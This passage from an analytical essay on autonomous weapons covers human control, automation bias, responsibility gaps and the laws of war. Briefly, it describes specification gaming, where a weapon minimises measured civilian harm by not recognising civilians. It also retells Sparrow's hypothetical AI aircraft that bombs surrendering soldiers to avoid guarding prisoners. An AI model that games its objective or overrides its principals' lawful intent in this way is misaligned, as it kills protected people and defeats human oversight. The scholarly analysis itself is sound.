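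Englert and colleagues apply this to a variant of the trolley problem. A suspected villain has written the software that controls a railway switch, and a robot with the complete code has to keep her in custody if the software would ever send a trolley towards workers on the track. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always decide correctly, even if the software is guaranteed to run quickly. In their military version, drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect the software and use deadly force if it is malicious.

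The proof is sound, but it concerns a machine that has to judge any possible program, on inputs of unlimited length, rather than predict one particular weapon. An ordinary layered neural network whose weights are fixed always stops after a set number of calculations. The weapon also has finite memory and a mission that ends, so in principle someone could check every sequence of inputs it could receive.

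In practice there are far too many sequences to check one by one. If a policy receives 19 16-bit numbers, there are 2³⁰⁴ possible inputs at a single moment, or about 3 × 10⁹¹. Provers can sometimes avoid checking each one, as with the rule about 40 kilometres. When they fail, it is usually because the calculation would take too long or there is no property worth proving, not because the problem is undecidable. Better tools can shorten the calculation, but they could not make an undecidable problem decidable.

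Englert and colleagues call their scenario artificial and accept that such cases may be rare. They also recommend requiring producers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This is consistent with their theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program but doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. A regulator could reject any weapon whose maker can't provide the proof.

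Even a program that solved the halting problem couldn't tell someone launching a loitering munition which vehicles will be on the road that afternoon.

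## How much prediction does human control require?

Testing and proof rarely tell anyone which action a weapon will take next. Some people conclude that nobody should use weapons with learned or evolved behaviour. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person may use force only if they control its effects.
2. To control the effects, they must foresee them well enough.
3. Nobody can foresee well enough what a weapon with learned or evolved behaviour will do.
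4. So nobody may use such a weapon.

The conclusion follows only if "well enough" means the same thing throughout the argument. It could mean knowing exactly which vehicle a munition will hit. Nobody can foresee that for most weapons that search for their own targets, but control would then require more foresight than commanders have in much of ordinary warfare. It could also mean knowing the worst the weapon could do, and where. Control plausibly requires that much foresight, but people can sometimes have it about a learned weapon.

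### Does using force require control?

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues that there must be a direct connection between a person's reasons for activating a weapon in particular circumstances and the consequences of the attack. It isn't enough that people developed, deployed and activated the weapon. If a weapon attacks someone who matches its target profile, the match explains what caused the attack but doesn't justify it.

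A person can also decide not to attack a lawful target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells Paul Scharre's story about his sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't target her, but an autonomous weapon might have done so legally.

Devitt says that an expert archer who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull has meaningful control, even though a gust might still move the arrow. A novice who shoots rashly lacks that control, even if the arrow happens to hit. Control therefore can't require steering a weapon all the way to its target, since nobody does that with an arrow.

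### Does control require foresight?

People can control something by foreseeing what it will do, by correcting it as they go, or by both. A driver can't foresee everything that will happen on a journey but controls the car by watching the road and steering. People have to foresee more when they can correct less. Someone who launches a munition without a data link can't correct it afterwards, so their control depends entirely on what they know at launch.

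Prediction isn't enough for control, since a person can predict a flood and be unable to stop it. The ICRC also notes that a weapon could be highly predictable in attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human agency and dignity.

A prediction can also be right by luck. In an example from Devitt, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when she receives a warning through a data feed that civilians are walking past it. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians are there. Her belief is true, and she had good reason to trust the feed, but she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

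A commander who relies on a classifier that recognises launchers by the sand around them is in a similar position. The commander's predictions come true on the test range for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. To foresee the effects "well enough", a commander must therefore have good reason to think the prediction will hold where the weapon will be used.

### Do learning and evolution make foresight impossible?

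Human control does not always require predicting exactly what a system will do. ALPHA's developers proposed a way to check its evolved rules by logic. A simple monitor can also keep an aircraft above a set height, whatever its learned policy outputs.

Weapons with no learned behaviour, such as landmines, can also be unpredictable. Much of the uncertainty comes from letting a sensor trigger the attack, and it would remain even if an engineer had written every line of the software.

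The argument is strongest against weapons that learn during use. The ICRC says that checks made before deployment would no longer be meaningful, and that the link between human intent and the outcome would "effectively be severed". This seems right about which targets the weapon selects. But if a separate clock switches the weapon off after ten minutes, and learning can't alter the clock, the user can still foresee when the danger will end, though that may not be enough for control.

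### Article 36 and control over each attack

The campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, according to Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. There is still no agreed definition. In its broadest form, as Hua sets it out, the idea has four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
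- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought and the context of use.
- A person acts in time and can intervene in time.
- People can attribute legal responsibility for the outcome.

In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human has made a legal judgement about each. They worried that people who decide only on the wider plan would know too little about the place and time of an attack to predict its outcome.

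This comes closest to requiring a person to know the single action the weapon will take, but how close depends on what counts as one attack. If a person approves an attack on a particular column of tanks during the next ten minutes, the weapon may still select which tank to hit. If one "attack" can last all day and cover a whole province, the requirement restricts very little.

### Responding to human reasons

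The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from guidance control, an idea from the debate about free will. As Devitt summarises it, a person has guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, change it for ethical reasons, and decide through their own reasoning.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

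Suppose a school bus stops beside a missile launcher just before a munition strikes, and the commander would have called off the attack. If the munition breaks off because of the bus, it responds to the commander's reasons in this case. If it can't respond to the bus, it fails the tracking condition, even if someone predicted its exact flight path. A landmine also fails the condition, although the person who laid it may understand completely how it works.

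On this account, someone has to know what would make the munition act differently, but nobody has to predict which launcher it will find. A low error rate is not enough, because a classifier could achieve one by responding to sand rather than to the launcher.

The condition is demanding because the law of war involves reasons that are hard to express as sensor readings, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Devitt describes an argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because they can't track such reasoning or adapt when the morally relevant facts change.

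### The ICRC and the limits of an attack

The ICRC treats predictability and reliability as ways of connecting a person's intent to the consequences. A person using a remote-controlled weapon chooses a specific vehicle, place and moment, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack vehicles with a certain signature, within a set area and a set period of minutes or hours.

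The ICRC doesn't consider every autonomous weapon unacceptable, although it thinks ethical concerns might rule out those that target people directly. It wants limits on the weapon's task, targets, surroundings, area and duration, along with supervision and the ability to switch it off. To meet these conditions, people mostly need to know the bounds of an attack.

The ICRC admits it is still an open question how close the connection between intent and consequences must be. A commander therefore can't use its account to decide whether thirty minutes over 10 square kilometres is acceptable.

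### Hua and control as predictability

Hua argues that for machine-learning weapons, human control may be unnecessary or even harmful. The argument builds on a standard from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, that a weapon's compliance with the law of war must be reasonably predictable. If it is, nobody needs to approve the weapon's individual attacks. Only behaviour that affects compliance has to be predictable, so the weapon's route could still be a surprise. Hua adds that developers should make compliance as likely as is feasible.

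This is closest to a requirement about the error rate. Such a requirement has the advantage of addressing unlawful harm directly, whereas a person can approve every attack and still get many of them wrong.

But Hua applies the standard to weapons that learn constantly, which are the hardest to make predictable. The standard could still work if learning changed a weapon's tactics without changing how often it broke the law. Hua doesn't show how developers could ensure this.

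Hua also relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found moves people hadn't considered. A computer can tell with certainty who has won a game of Go, but no equally reliable score exists for civilian harm. A weapon trained to minimise the harm it measures might do so by failing to recognise people as civilians, which would be specification gaming.

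Hua gives an example meant to show that a human override can make things worse. A weapon selects target X, where a strike would cause ten civilian casualties, and a supervisor switches to target Y because it looks more lawful. As printed, striking Y causes fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right. Hua presumably meant more than ten. Even with that correction, the example assumes that the weapon's estimate is correct and that the supervisor has no good way of knowing this.

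### Comparing the requirements

| Account | What someone must know beforehand |
| --- | --- |
| Roff and Moyes | The target and its surroundings, for each attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | What the weapon responds to, and what would make it stop |
| ICRC | The kind of target, the area, the duration and the surroundings |
| Hua | How likely the weapon is to comply with the law |

These requirements can favour different weapons. Suppose munition A searches a city and attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 attacks, and each mistake kills 50 people. Munition B operates in a closed area and is wrong once in 20 attacks, and each mistake kills one person. Both kill an average of 0.05 people by mistake per attack. Someone who cares mainly about error rates would choose A, while someone who cares mainly about bounding the worst mistake would choose B.

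### Soldiers are unpredictable too

A commander who sends a platoon into a village can't predict whom each soldier will shoot at, so if control required such predictions, no commander would ever have control. The ICRC accepts that nothing is completely predictable, not even weapons under direct human control.

One reply is that soldiers can understand the purpose of an order, ask about it and refuse it. Commanders also know from experience the mistakes that tired or frightened people make, but they have no similar experience from which to predict that a classifier will mistake a bus under a tree for a launcher.

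Soldiers' mistakes also tend to be more varied than a classifier's. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 3 per cent chance of misjudging a particular bus, about three will misjudge it, whereas 100 copies of a classifier share their faults. The difference is one of degree, because a false briefing can mislead a whole platoon.

The comparison with soldiers is a good objection to demanding knowledge of every action, but it doesn't show that a learned weapon meets the lower standard that soldiers meet.

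### Might machines obey the law better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines might eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it could hold its fire until it was more certain of its target. It also wouldn't shoot out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. If Arkin is right, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

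Suppose soldiers wrongly killed five civilians in every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon killed two. Someone who still insisted on soldiers would have to explain why human control is worth three more deaths. Some would answer that how people die matters as well as how many die, and that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. People who judge weapons only by their results would find this hard to accept.

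Nobody has shown that such figures are realistic. The ICRC says claims of reduced risk to civilians are contentious without supporting evidence and depend heavily on context. A fair test would compare the weapon with people doing the same tasks, in conditions like those of its intended use.

The comparison should also include the best human-controlled alternative. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), a report on an expert meeting at which Arkin spoke, records the view that remotely operated weapons could provide many of the same advantages. Like an autonomous weapon, a drone pilot far from the battlefield doesn't have to shoot in self-defence.

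Arkin's argument still requires prediction. To justify using a weapon because it makes fewer mistakes on average, someone has to predict its error rate in the coming war, rather than the outcome of each attack. This prediction is also difficult and may fail, because conditions in the war can differ from those in the training data and the enemy chooses how to act.

### Deciding in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that people exercise control before a mission through an "advance control directive". The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which people set out what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Before writing a control directive, the people responsible would work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials.

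Devitt identifies three situations in which people struggle to follow events as they happen. Many machines may act at once, as in a swarm. A machine may act too fast, as when it responds to a cyberattack. Or so little may happen that people stop paying attention, as on a long underwater patrol. People could prepare with a simulator that slows down the fast events and speeds up the slow ones, so that they can think each decision through.

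This has an advantage over approval in the moment, because training can speed up a person's gut reactions but, Devitt argues, it can't speed up careful deliberation. American warship crews already do something similar when they prepare packages of settings for the Aegis combat system before a mission.

The medical comparison has a limit, however. A doctor or relative can interpret a patient's directive when it doesn't quite fit the situation, but nobody can do this for a munition without a data link. The preparation is also only as good as the simulator. Devitt offers a method but doesn't specify operational limits, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

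### Can a supervisor keep up?

With its 6.5-millisecond cycle, ALPHA can make dozens of decisions before a person could react to the first. Ernest and Cohen also report that, excluding data handling, ALPHA averaged more than 1,100 cycles a second. That would allow at least 165 to 330 decisions within a human reaction time, which doesn't include the time a pilot would need to think.

Supervising the firing may be easier than these figures suggest, because most cycles only update a plan. In the published scenario, ALPHA's four aircraft carry four missiles each, so it can fire at most 16. The two sides start 54 nautical miles apart, and Ernest and Cohen say that modern fighters close on each other at more than 1,500 miles an hour. Flying straight at each other at that speed, they would meet in about two and a half minutes. ALPHA would run about 23,000 cycles in that time, but a person approving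 every shot would get at most 16 requests, or one every nine seconds on average.

A person could press a button within nine seconds but may not have time to judge the shot, and several requests could come at once. ALPHA's decoy tactic depends on firing at the right moment, so even a short delay for approval might spoil it. The person would also judge only the final shots, after ALPHA's manoeuvres had already created a situation in which refusing could be dangerous.

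Some defensive weapons attack faster than any person can intervene. The ICRC notes that a supervisor may be able to stop such a weapon only after a bad attack, to prevent further ones. If a weapon can attack once a second and its supervisor needs five seconds to notice a mistake and switch it off, about five more attacks could follow.

### Approval without judgement

Even with plenty of time, a person may just agree with the machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's statement that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation added that automation can implement human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh accordingly distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on trust in how the system performs.

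Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong. The ICRC points to accidents in which drivers relied too heavily on their cars' limited "autopilot" systems. It also describes a related problem in aviation, where a pilot had to take over after the autopilot failed but didn't understand the situation well enough to respond correctly. In 2003, a Patriot operator approved a shot at a British Tornado, relying on a system that had misidentified the aircraft.

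These accidents show that over-reliance can be deadly, but not how common it is among weapon operators. Some supposed examples are also doubtful. Hua cites a discussion of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so trusting the display more might have helped.

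Hua expects machine learning to make automation bias worse, because operators who know that a system is sophisticated but can't see how it works may trust it more. Operators can also reject a correct decision because it looks strange. Hua therefore recommends testing each weapon with different operators as well as on different battlefields.

The results could show whether approval adds anything. Suppose a weapon recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong:

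| Operator | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Deferential | 2 of 50 | 5 of 950 |
| Vetoes one in ten at random | 5 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

All three operators can refuse an attack. The one who vetoes at random stops more wrong attacks than the deferential one but shows no judgement, because the veto rate is 10 per cent for both right and wrong attacks. The important measure is how much more often an operator refuses when the machine is wrong than when it is right. A rule that a person must approve every attack doesn't guarantee any difference between the two rates.

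### What loitering munitions have already changed

Some of these problems already arise with weapons in service. According to the University of Southern Denmark, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines whether the development, testing and fielding of loitering munitions since the 1980s have affected practices and social norms of human control. Bode and Watts also published a catalogue of these weapons. Their question differs from whether future weapons might escape control, because armed forces can gradually accept weaker control without deciding to.

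In *Loitering munitions* (2023), Bode and Watts argue that these weapons set problematic precedents for human control and that binding international rules are urgently needed. They point to recent use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. They acknowledge that some loitering munitions cannot use sensors to find targets, because omitting this capability lowers production costs. Operators usually approve the attacks, according to the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, but some munitions appear able to attack without approval.

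A comparison with older defensive guns supports part of Bode and Watts's concern. Kayser and Pletsch explain that the user of such a gun knows roughly where it will apply force and is present, so they can notice changes and adjust the weapon or switch it off. The operator of a distant loitering munition that searches for vehicles by itself has neither advantage. The operator still keeps much of the control if they must approve each strike over a working video link.

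Measuring how much control the munition's operators have in practice would require records of how long they looked at each target, how often they refused an attack, and how often they were right to refuse. The munition's technical abilities don't show this.

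## Who is responsible when nobody foresaw what the weapon did?

People usually blame someone for a death only if that person could have known it might happen and could have prevented it. If a weapon with learned behaviour kills the wrong people in a way nobody foresaw, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias on machines that learn

The argument began with machines in general. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Operators have control because they know from the manual what to expect.

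A machine that learns in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has covered, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision depended on pictures the vehicle took after landing. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to deserve the blame.

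Matthias thinks programmers have less control with each successive technique. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. Someone who trains a neural network still chooses its structure, but can find out what it has learned only by testing it. With a genetic algorithm, the designer still chooses the symbols that encode a candidate and what they mean. In genetic programming, where the search writes the program itself, Matthias says the designer loses that choice too. This goes too far, since the Australian researchers who evolved behaviour trees chose the actions, the checks and the fitness function themselves.

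His argument depends most on the machine learning during use. He describes reinforcement learning as having no separate training phase, so the machine improves partly by making mistakes in use. But if developers freeze a policy before anyone uses it, they and the testers have some chance of finding its faults.

Matthias also argues that statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors. This seems too hasty for weapons. Suppose a munition wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles and encounters 50 of them before it finds a real target. The chance that it attacks one of the 50 is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent. Whoever launches it can therefore foresee that about one such mission in ten will hit a civilian vehicle.

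### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the people they kill. In his view, a war is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He considers this the least that people owe an enemy, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

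In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The AI has correctly identified the surrender and attacks for a reason, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners.

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were negligent. But if they warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

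The commander is a more obvious candidate, since commanders already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow replies that if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine whom it attacks, so blaming the commander is unfair.

Sparrow thinks the machine can't be responsible either. In his view, nobody can be morally responsible unless others could punish them, and punishment requires real suffering, which no foreseeable weapon is capable of. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but who aren't fully responsible for what they do.

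Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. It concerns machines that learn from experience and form and revise something like beliefs and values. He accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict it, the comparison with artillery may be close enough to hold the commander responsible. An image recogniser that no longer learns has no values and no reasons for killing anyone, so by Sparrow's standard the commander who uses it can probably still be responsible.

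### A drilling rig that looks like a launcher

Suppose a munition searches a few square kilometres for mobile rocket launchers. Its recognition software no longer learns, and in tests it mistook 4 of 2,000 civilian vehicles for launchers. The training and test images included cars, buses, lorries and tractors, but no truck-mounted drilling rigs, which carry a long steel mast folded down over the roof. The munition attacks a rig on its way to drill a well and kills the crew of three.

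| | What they knew | What they perhaps should have known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Which vehicles were in the training pictures | That some civilian vehicles have a long mast on top |
| Tester | Which vehicles were in the test | That the error rate might not hold for other types |
| Commander | The area, the time limit and the reported error rate | Which civilian vehicles were working in the area |
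| State | All of this, but in different offices | That nobody had compared the test with the area of use |

The developer can't photograph every vehicle in the world, so whether missing one type is negligent depends on how hard that type was to find. An hour with a catalogue of construction equipment would have turned up drilling rigs, but no reasonable search would have found a one-off machine that a farmer had built himself.

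The tester should at least have listed the vehicle types in the report. Otherwise a commander who knows about the rigs can't tell that the recogniser has never been shown one. The state could have required this list and a check of it against local traffic. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that governments are responsible for setting requirements for weapons and can use those requirements to protect civilians better.

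The developer may have known the pictures contained no rigs, and the commander's staff may have known there were rigs in the area, without anyone knowing both. In that case, the failure comes from how the organisation shares information, and could have happened with hand-written software. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that accountability gaps in general come from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. That argument fits this version of the case well, but not the farmer's home-made machine, which nobody could reasonably have found.

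### Changing one fact at a time

If the developer knew that rigs were missing from the data and hid it, most of the blame moves to the developer, because the commander relied on a misleading report. If the developer clearly warned the army, responsibility passes to whoever used the munition near drilling rigs, as Sparrow says of acknowledged limitations in general. But if the warning was in a technical annex that the commander never received, the blame falls on the people who should have passed it on.

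Now suppose the developer knew nothing, but on the morning of the launch an intelligence officer told the commander that a rig working in the area looked like a launcher from above. The commander launched without checking. The commander carries most of the blame, regardless of how the recogniser works or who trained it.

Finally, suppose the training data did include rigs and the recogniser labelled them correctly in every test, but it kept learning in flight and in the second hour began to label rigs as launchers. The developer's data were complete, the tester's results were correct, and the commander had no warning. This case is much closer to Matthias's Mars vehicle.

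However, someone decided to let the weapon learn during its mission. Miller (2025) suggests that a weapon that can't do this may be only slightly unpredictable. People who could have switched the learning off, and had no pressing need for it, therefore chose the extra risk. This makes it easier to blame those who approved the weapon, even though the learning makes it harder to blame anyone for the particular error.

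### Blame, crime and compensation

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Separating them removes part of the puzzle, because they have different requirements.

Carelessness can be enough for moral blame, but criminal liability for a war crime usually requires intent, or at least recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. In the original version of the drilling-rig case, probably nobody committed a crime, even if the developer was careless. The commander who ignored the warning might have committed one, if prosecutors could prove the commander understood it.

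Commanders can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a munition can't commit a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other existing doctrines that might cover such cases.

Compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. A state can pay the drillers' families simply because its weapon killed them, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But the families can be paid without learning why the crew died, and the army can still launch the same munition the next day.

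Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, while a "control misalignment" is a problem with who has control. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. If someone hid the missing rigs and the emails are gone, better record-keeping would have helped. If the commander has to launch without knowing what the munition was tested on, and the developer who knows has no say in where it flies, better records won't put control in the right place.

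### Is it reckless to field an unpredictable weapon?

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody chose to use the weapon. Miller argues that if authorities knew, or should have known, that a weapon could have unpredictable and deadly results, they are morally responsible for those results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. In one of his examples, which is much like the drilling rig case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and no human controller can intervene.

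Wood (2024) likewise thinks someone is obviously responsible, in almost all cases, for the decision to deploy and everything that follows from it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander had control, because they could have chosen not to activate the weapon.

That last argument leaves out what people knew. A driver chooses to start the car but isn't to blame for a crash caused by a hidden defect. The argument is much stronger when people knew about the danger, but even then reckless risks have to be separated from reasonable ones. Suppose the only alternative to the munition was an artillery barrage that would have killed five civilians on average. With a 10 per cent chance of a mistake that kills three, the munition would kill 0.3 on average. Launching it was the better choice, and it would be wrong to call the commander reckless even if it hit the rig. The argument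 therefore covers careless deployment, but not deaths that follow a careful and reasonable decision.

Luck also complicates blame. Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions on identical information, and one munition hits a launcher while the other hits a drilling rig. If the fault lies in taking the risk, both commanders are equally to blame, though only one killed the drillers. Many people would accept that, much as they blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. But it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of who is responsible for the deaths.

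### Can several people share the responsibility?

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the whole military chain of command instead of searching for one culprit. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that because a machine can't bear responsibility, all of it stays with people: designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for where they put it, and operators for checking its output. But Sparrow also thinks the machine can't be responsible, which is partly why he finds a gap. The machine's inability to bear responsibility doesn't show that a person must bear it, since a landslide can't bear responsibility either, and not every landslide is someone's fault.

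Kiener makes a better argument for the same side in *AI and Responsibility*. He thinks AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He distinguishes having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it, and thinks people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything right. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he was being careful.

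By this test, the developer, the tester and the commander may all owe the drillers' families an explanation. That would give the families some of what Sparrow wanted for them. But the commander can only explain why they launched the munition, and the developer how they collected the pictures. Because nobody had a reason for attacking the rig, nobody can give the families one.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken it for everyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect. Kiener accepts that having many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. An army could reduce the problem by naming, before any launch, the person who must compare the tested vehicle types with local traffic, but this works only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

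### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* assumes that some responsibility gaps are real and examines whether a person could close one just by declaring that they take responsibility. A commander might, for example, promise before the launch to answer for whatever the munition does, including what nobody could foresee. Some philosophers who favour this approach insist that the commander must know the risks and be free to refuse. They would also allow it only for weapons that aren't meant to kill, because otherwise the commander is risking other people's lives.

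A promise like this can create a duty to explain, apologise or resign. But even after such a promise, punishing a careful commander for the drillers' deaths would mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong. It's also hard to be sure that an officer makes the promise freely, since one who refuses may lose the post. Devitt describes how a sane and rational soldier can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a complex system much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

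Someone also has to enforce the promise of accountability. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. Military personnel decided to strike, and no learning machine intervened between their decision and the deaths. An investigation found no violation of law, and in December the Pentagon said it would not punish anyone. An army may hold nobody to account even when people clearly made the decision, so closing the responsibility gap in theory might change little for victims' families.

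### Can the state answer for it?

The drillers' families may have a claim against the state even if they can't find a guilty individual. International law treats what soldiers do on duty as the conduct of their state. If the strike broke a rule that binds the state, the state owes reparation, even if the failure came from several offices that each did slightly too little. State responsibility suits the original version of the case much better than a search for one culprit.

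But the state has to have broken a rule, and a reasonable mistake about a target may not break one. If it doesn't, any payment would be voluntary. The families would also need evidence about the training data and the test, and the state and its supplier hold most of it.

Holding the state responsible does less to deter the people who make the decisions than punishing them individually would. The Nuremberg judges insisted on punishing individuals because they thought international law could not be enforced by blaming abstract entities. If the treasury pays for every mistaken strike, the officers who choose the weapons may come to treat the payments as a routine expense.

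### Are some gaps tolerable?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Matthias and Sparrow themselves offer the deflationists some support. Matthias describes a Mars vehicle that has no ability to learn and falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with its radio signals delayed by 20 minutes. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody can justly be blamed. If everyone took reasonable care, the attack on the drilling rig might be one of those accidents.

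Sparrow objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether weapons with learned behaviour fit that description depends partly on how often investigations of wrongful strikes would find nobody who should have known better. There are no published figures for this, and there can't be until armed forces investigate such strikes and release the results.

The comparison with the Mars vehicle also leaves out who bears the risk. The people who sent the vehicle lost their own property. The drillers didn't choose the munition and gained nothing from it, while the army that chose it would benefit from a rule that excuses everyone. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the army, rather than the families, when deciding whether it looked for missing vehicle types.

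Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, connects this disagreement to older philosophical disputes about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter. Sparrow ties responsibility to blame and punishment, while Kiener ties it to owing someone an answer. So two people could agree on every fact about the drilling rig but disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap.

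## What do law and policy require of unpredictable weapons?

A state owes reparation for a strike only if the strike was unlawful. Several of the main rules of war depend on what the attacker could foresee, so they already restrict weapons with learned behaviour, even though no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

### The rules that depend on foresight

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the most important ones:

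- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that it isn't.
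- Indiscriminate attacks: nobody may use a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires.

The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, but customary law, which binds states without a treaty, includes similar rules.

None of these rules requires an exact prediction. An artillery crew doesn't know where each shell will land, and a commander hasn't broken the proportionality rule if a careful estimate of civilian harm turns out to be wrong. But a commander with no basis for an estimate can't weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

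Suppose a munition will search for a single rocket launcher. There is a 90 per cent chance that the launcher is in an open field, where a strike would kill no civilians, and a 10 per cent chance that it is beside a school, where a strike would kill 20. The expected number of civilian deaths is two. Suppose also that destroying the launcher would justify two civilian deaths but not 20.

Judged by its average outcome, the launch looks lawful. But a pilot who found the launcher beside the school would have to hold fire. The ICRC holds that a commander must assess every possible strike, which would rule out the launch unless the search area excluded the school. That seems the better reading here, because otherwise a commander could escape the duty to call off an attack by choosing a weapon that can't be called off. It becomes too strict if the chance of a strike beside the school is one in a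 million, since artillery carries similar risks. The protocol sets no threshold for that chance and no maximum error rate for a classifier.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. Ukraine's delegate said in a September 2026 debate that some states that haven't joined the protocol have effective review procedures, while some that have joined have none, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

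Lawyers who review a weapon with learned behaviour depend heavily on test results, which describe only the version tested. Suppose the first version mistakes 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets, and all 20 are drilling rigs. Developers retrain it, and the new version also makes 20 mistakes, but all 20 are ambulances. The error rate is 2 per cent both times, so a reviewer who compared only the rates would miss the change. It matters because the law gives ambulances special protection, and an army may be operating where there are many ambulances and no rigs.

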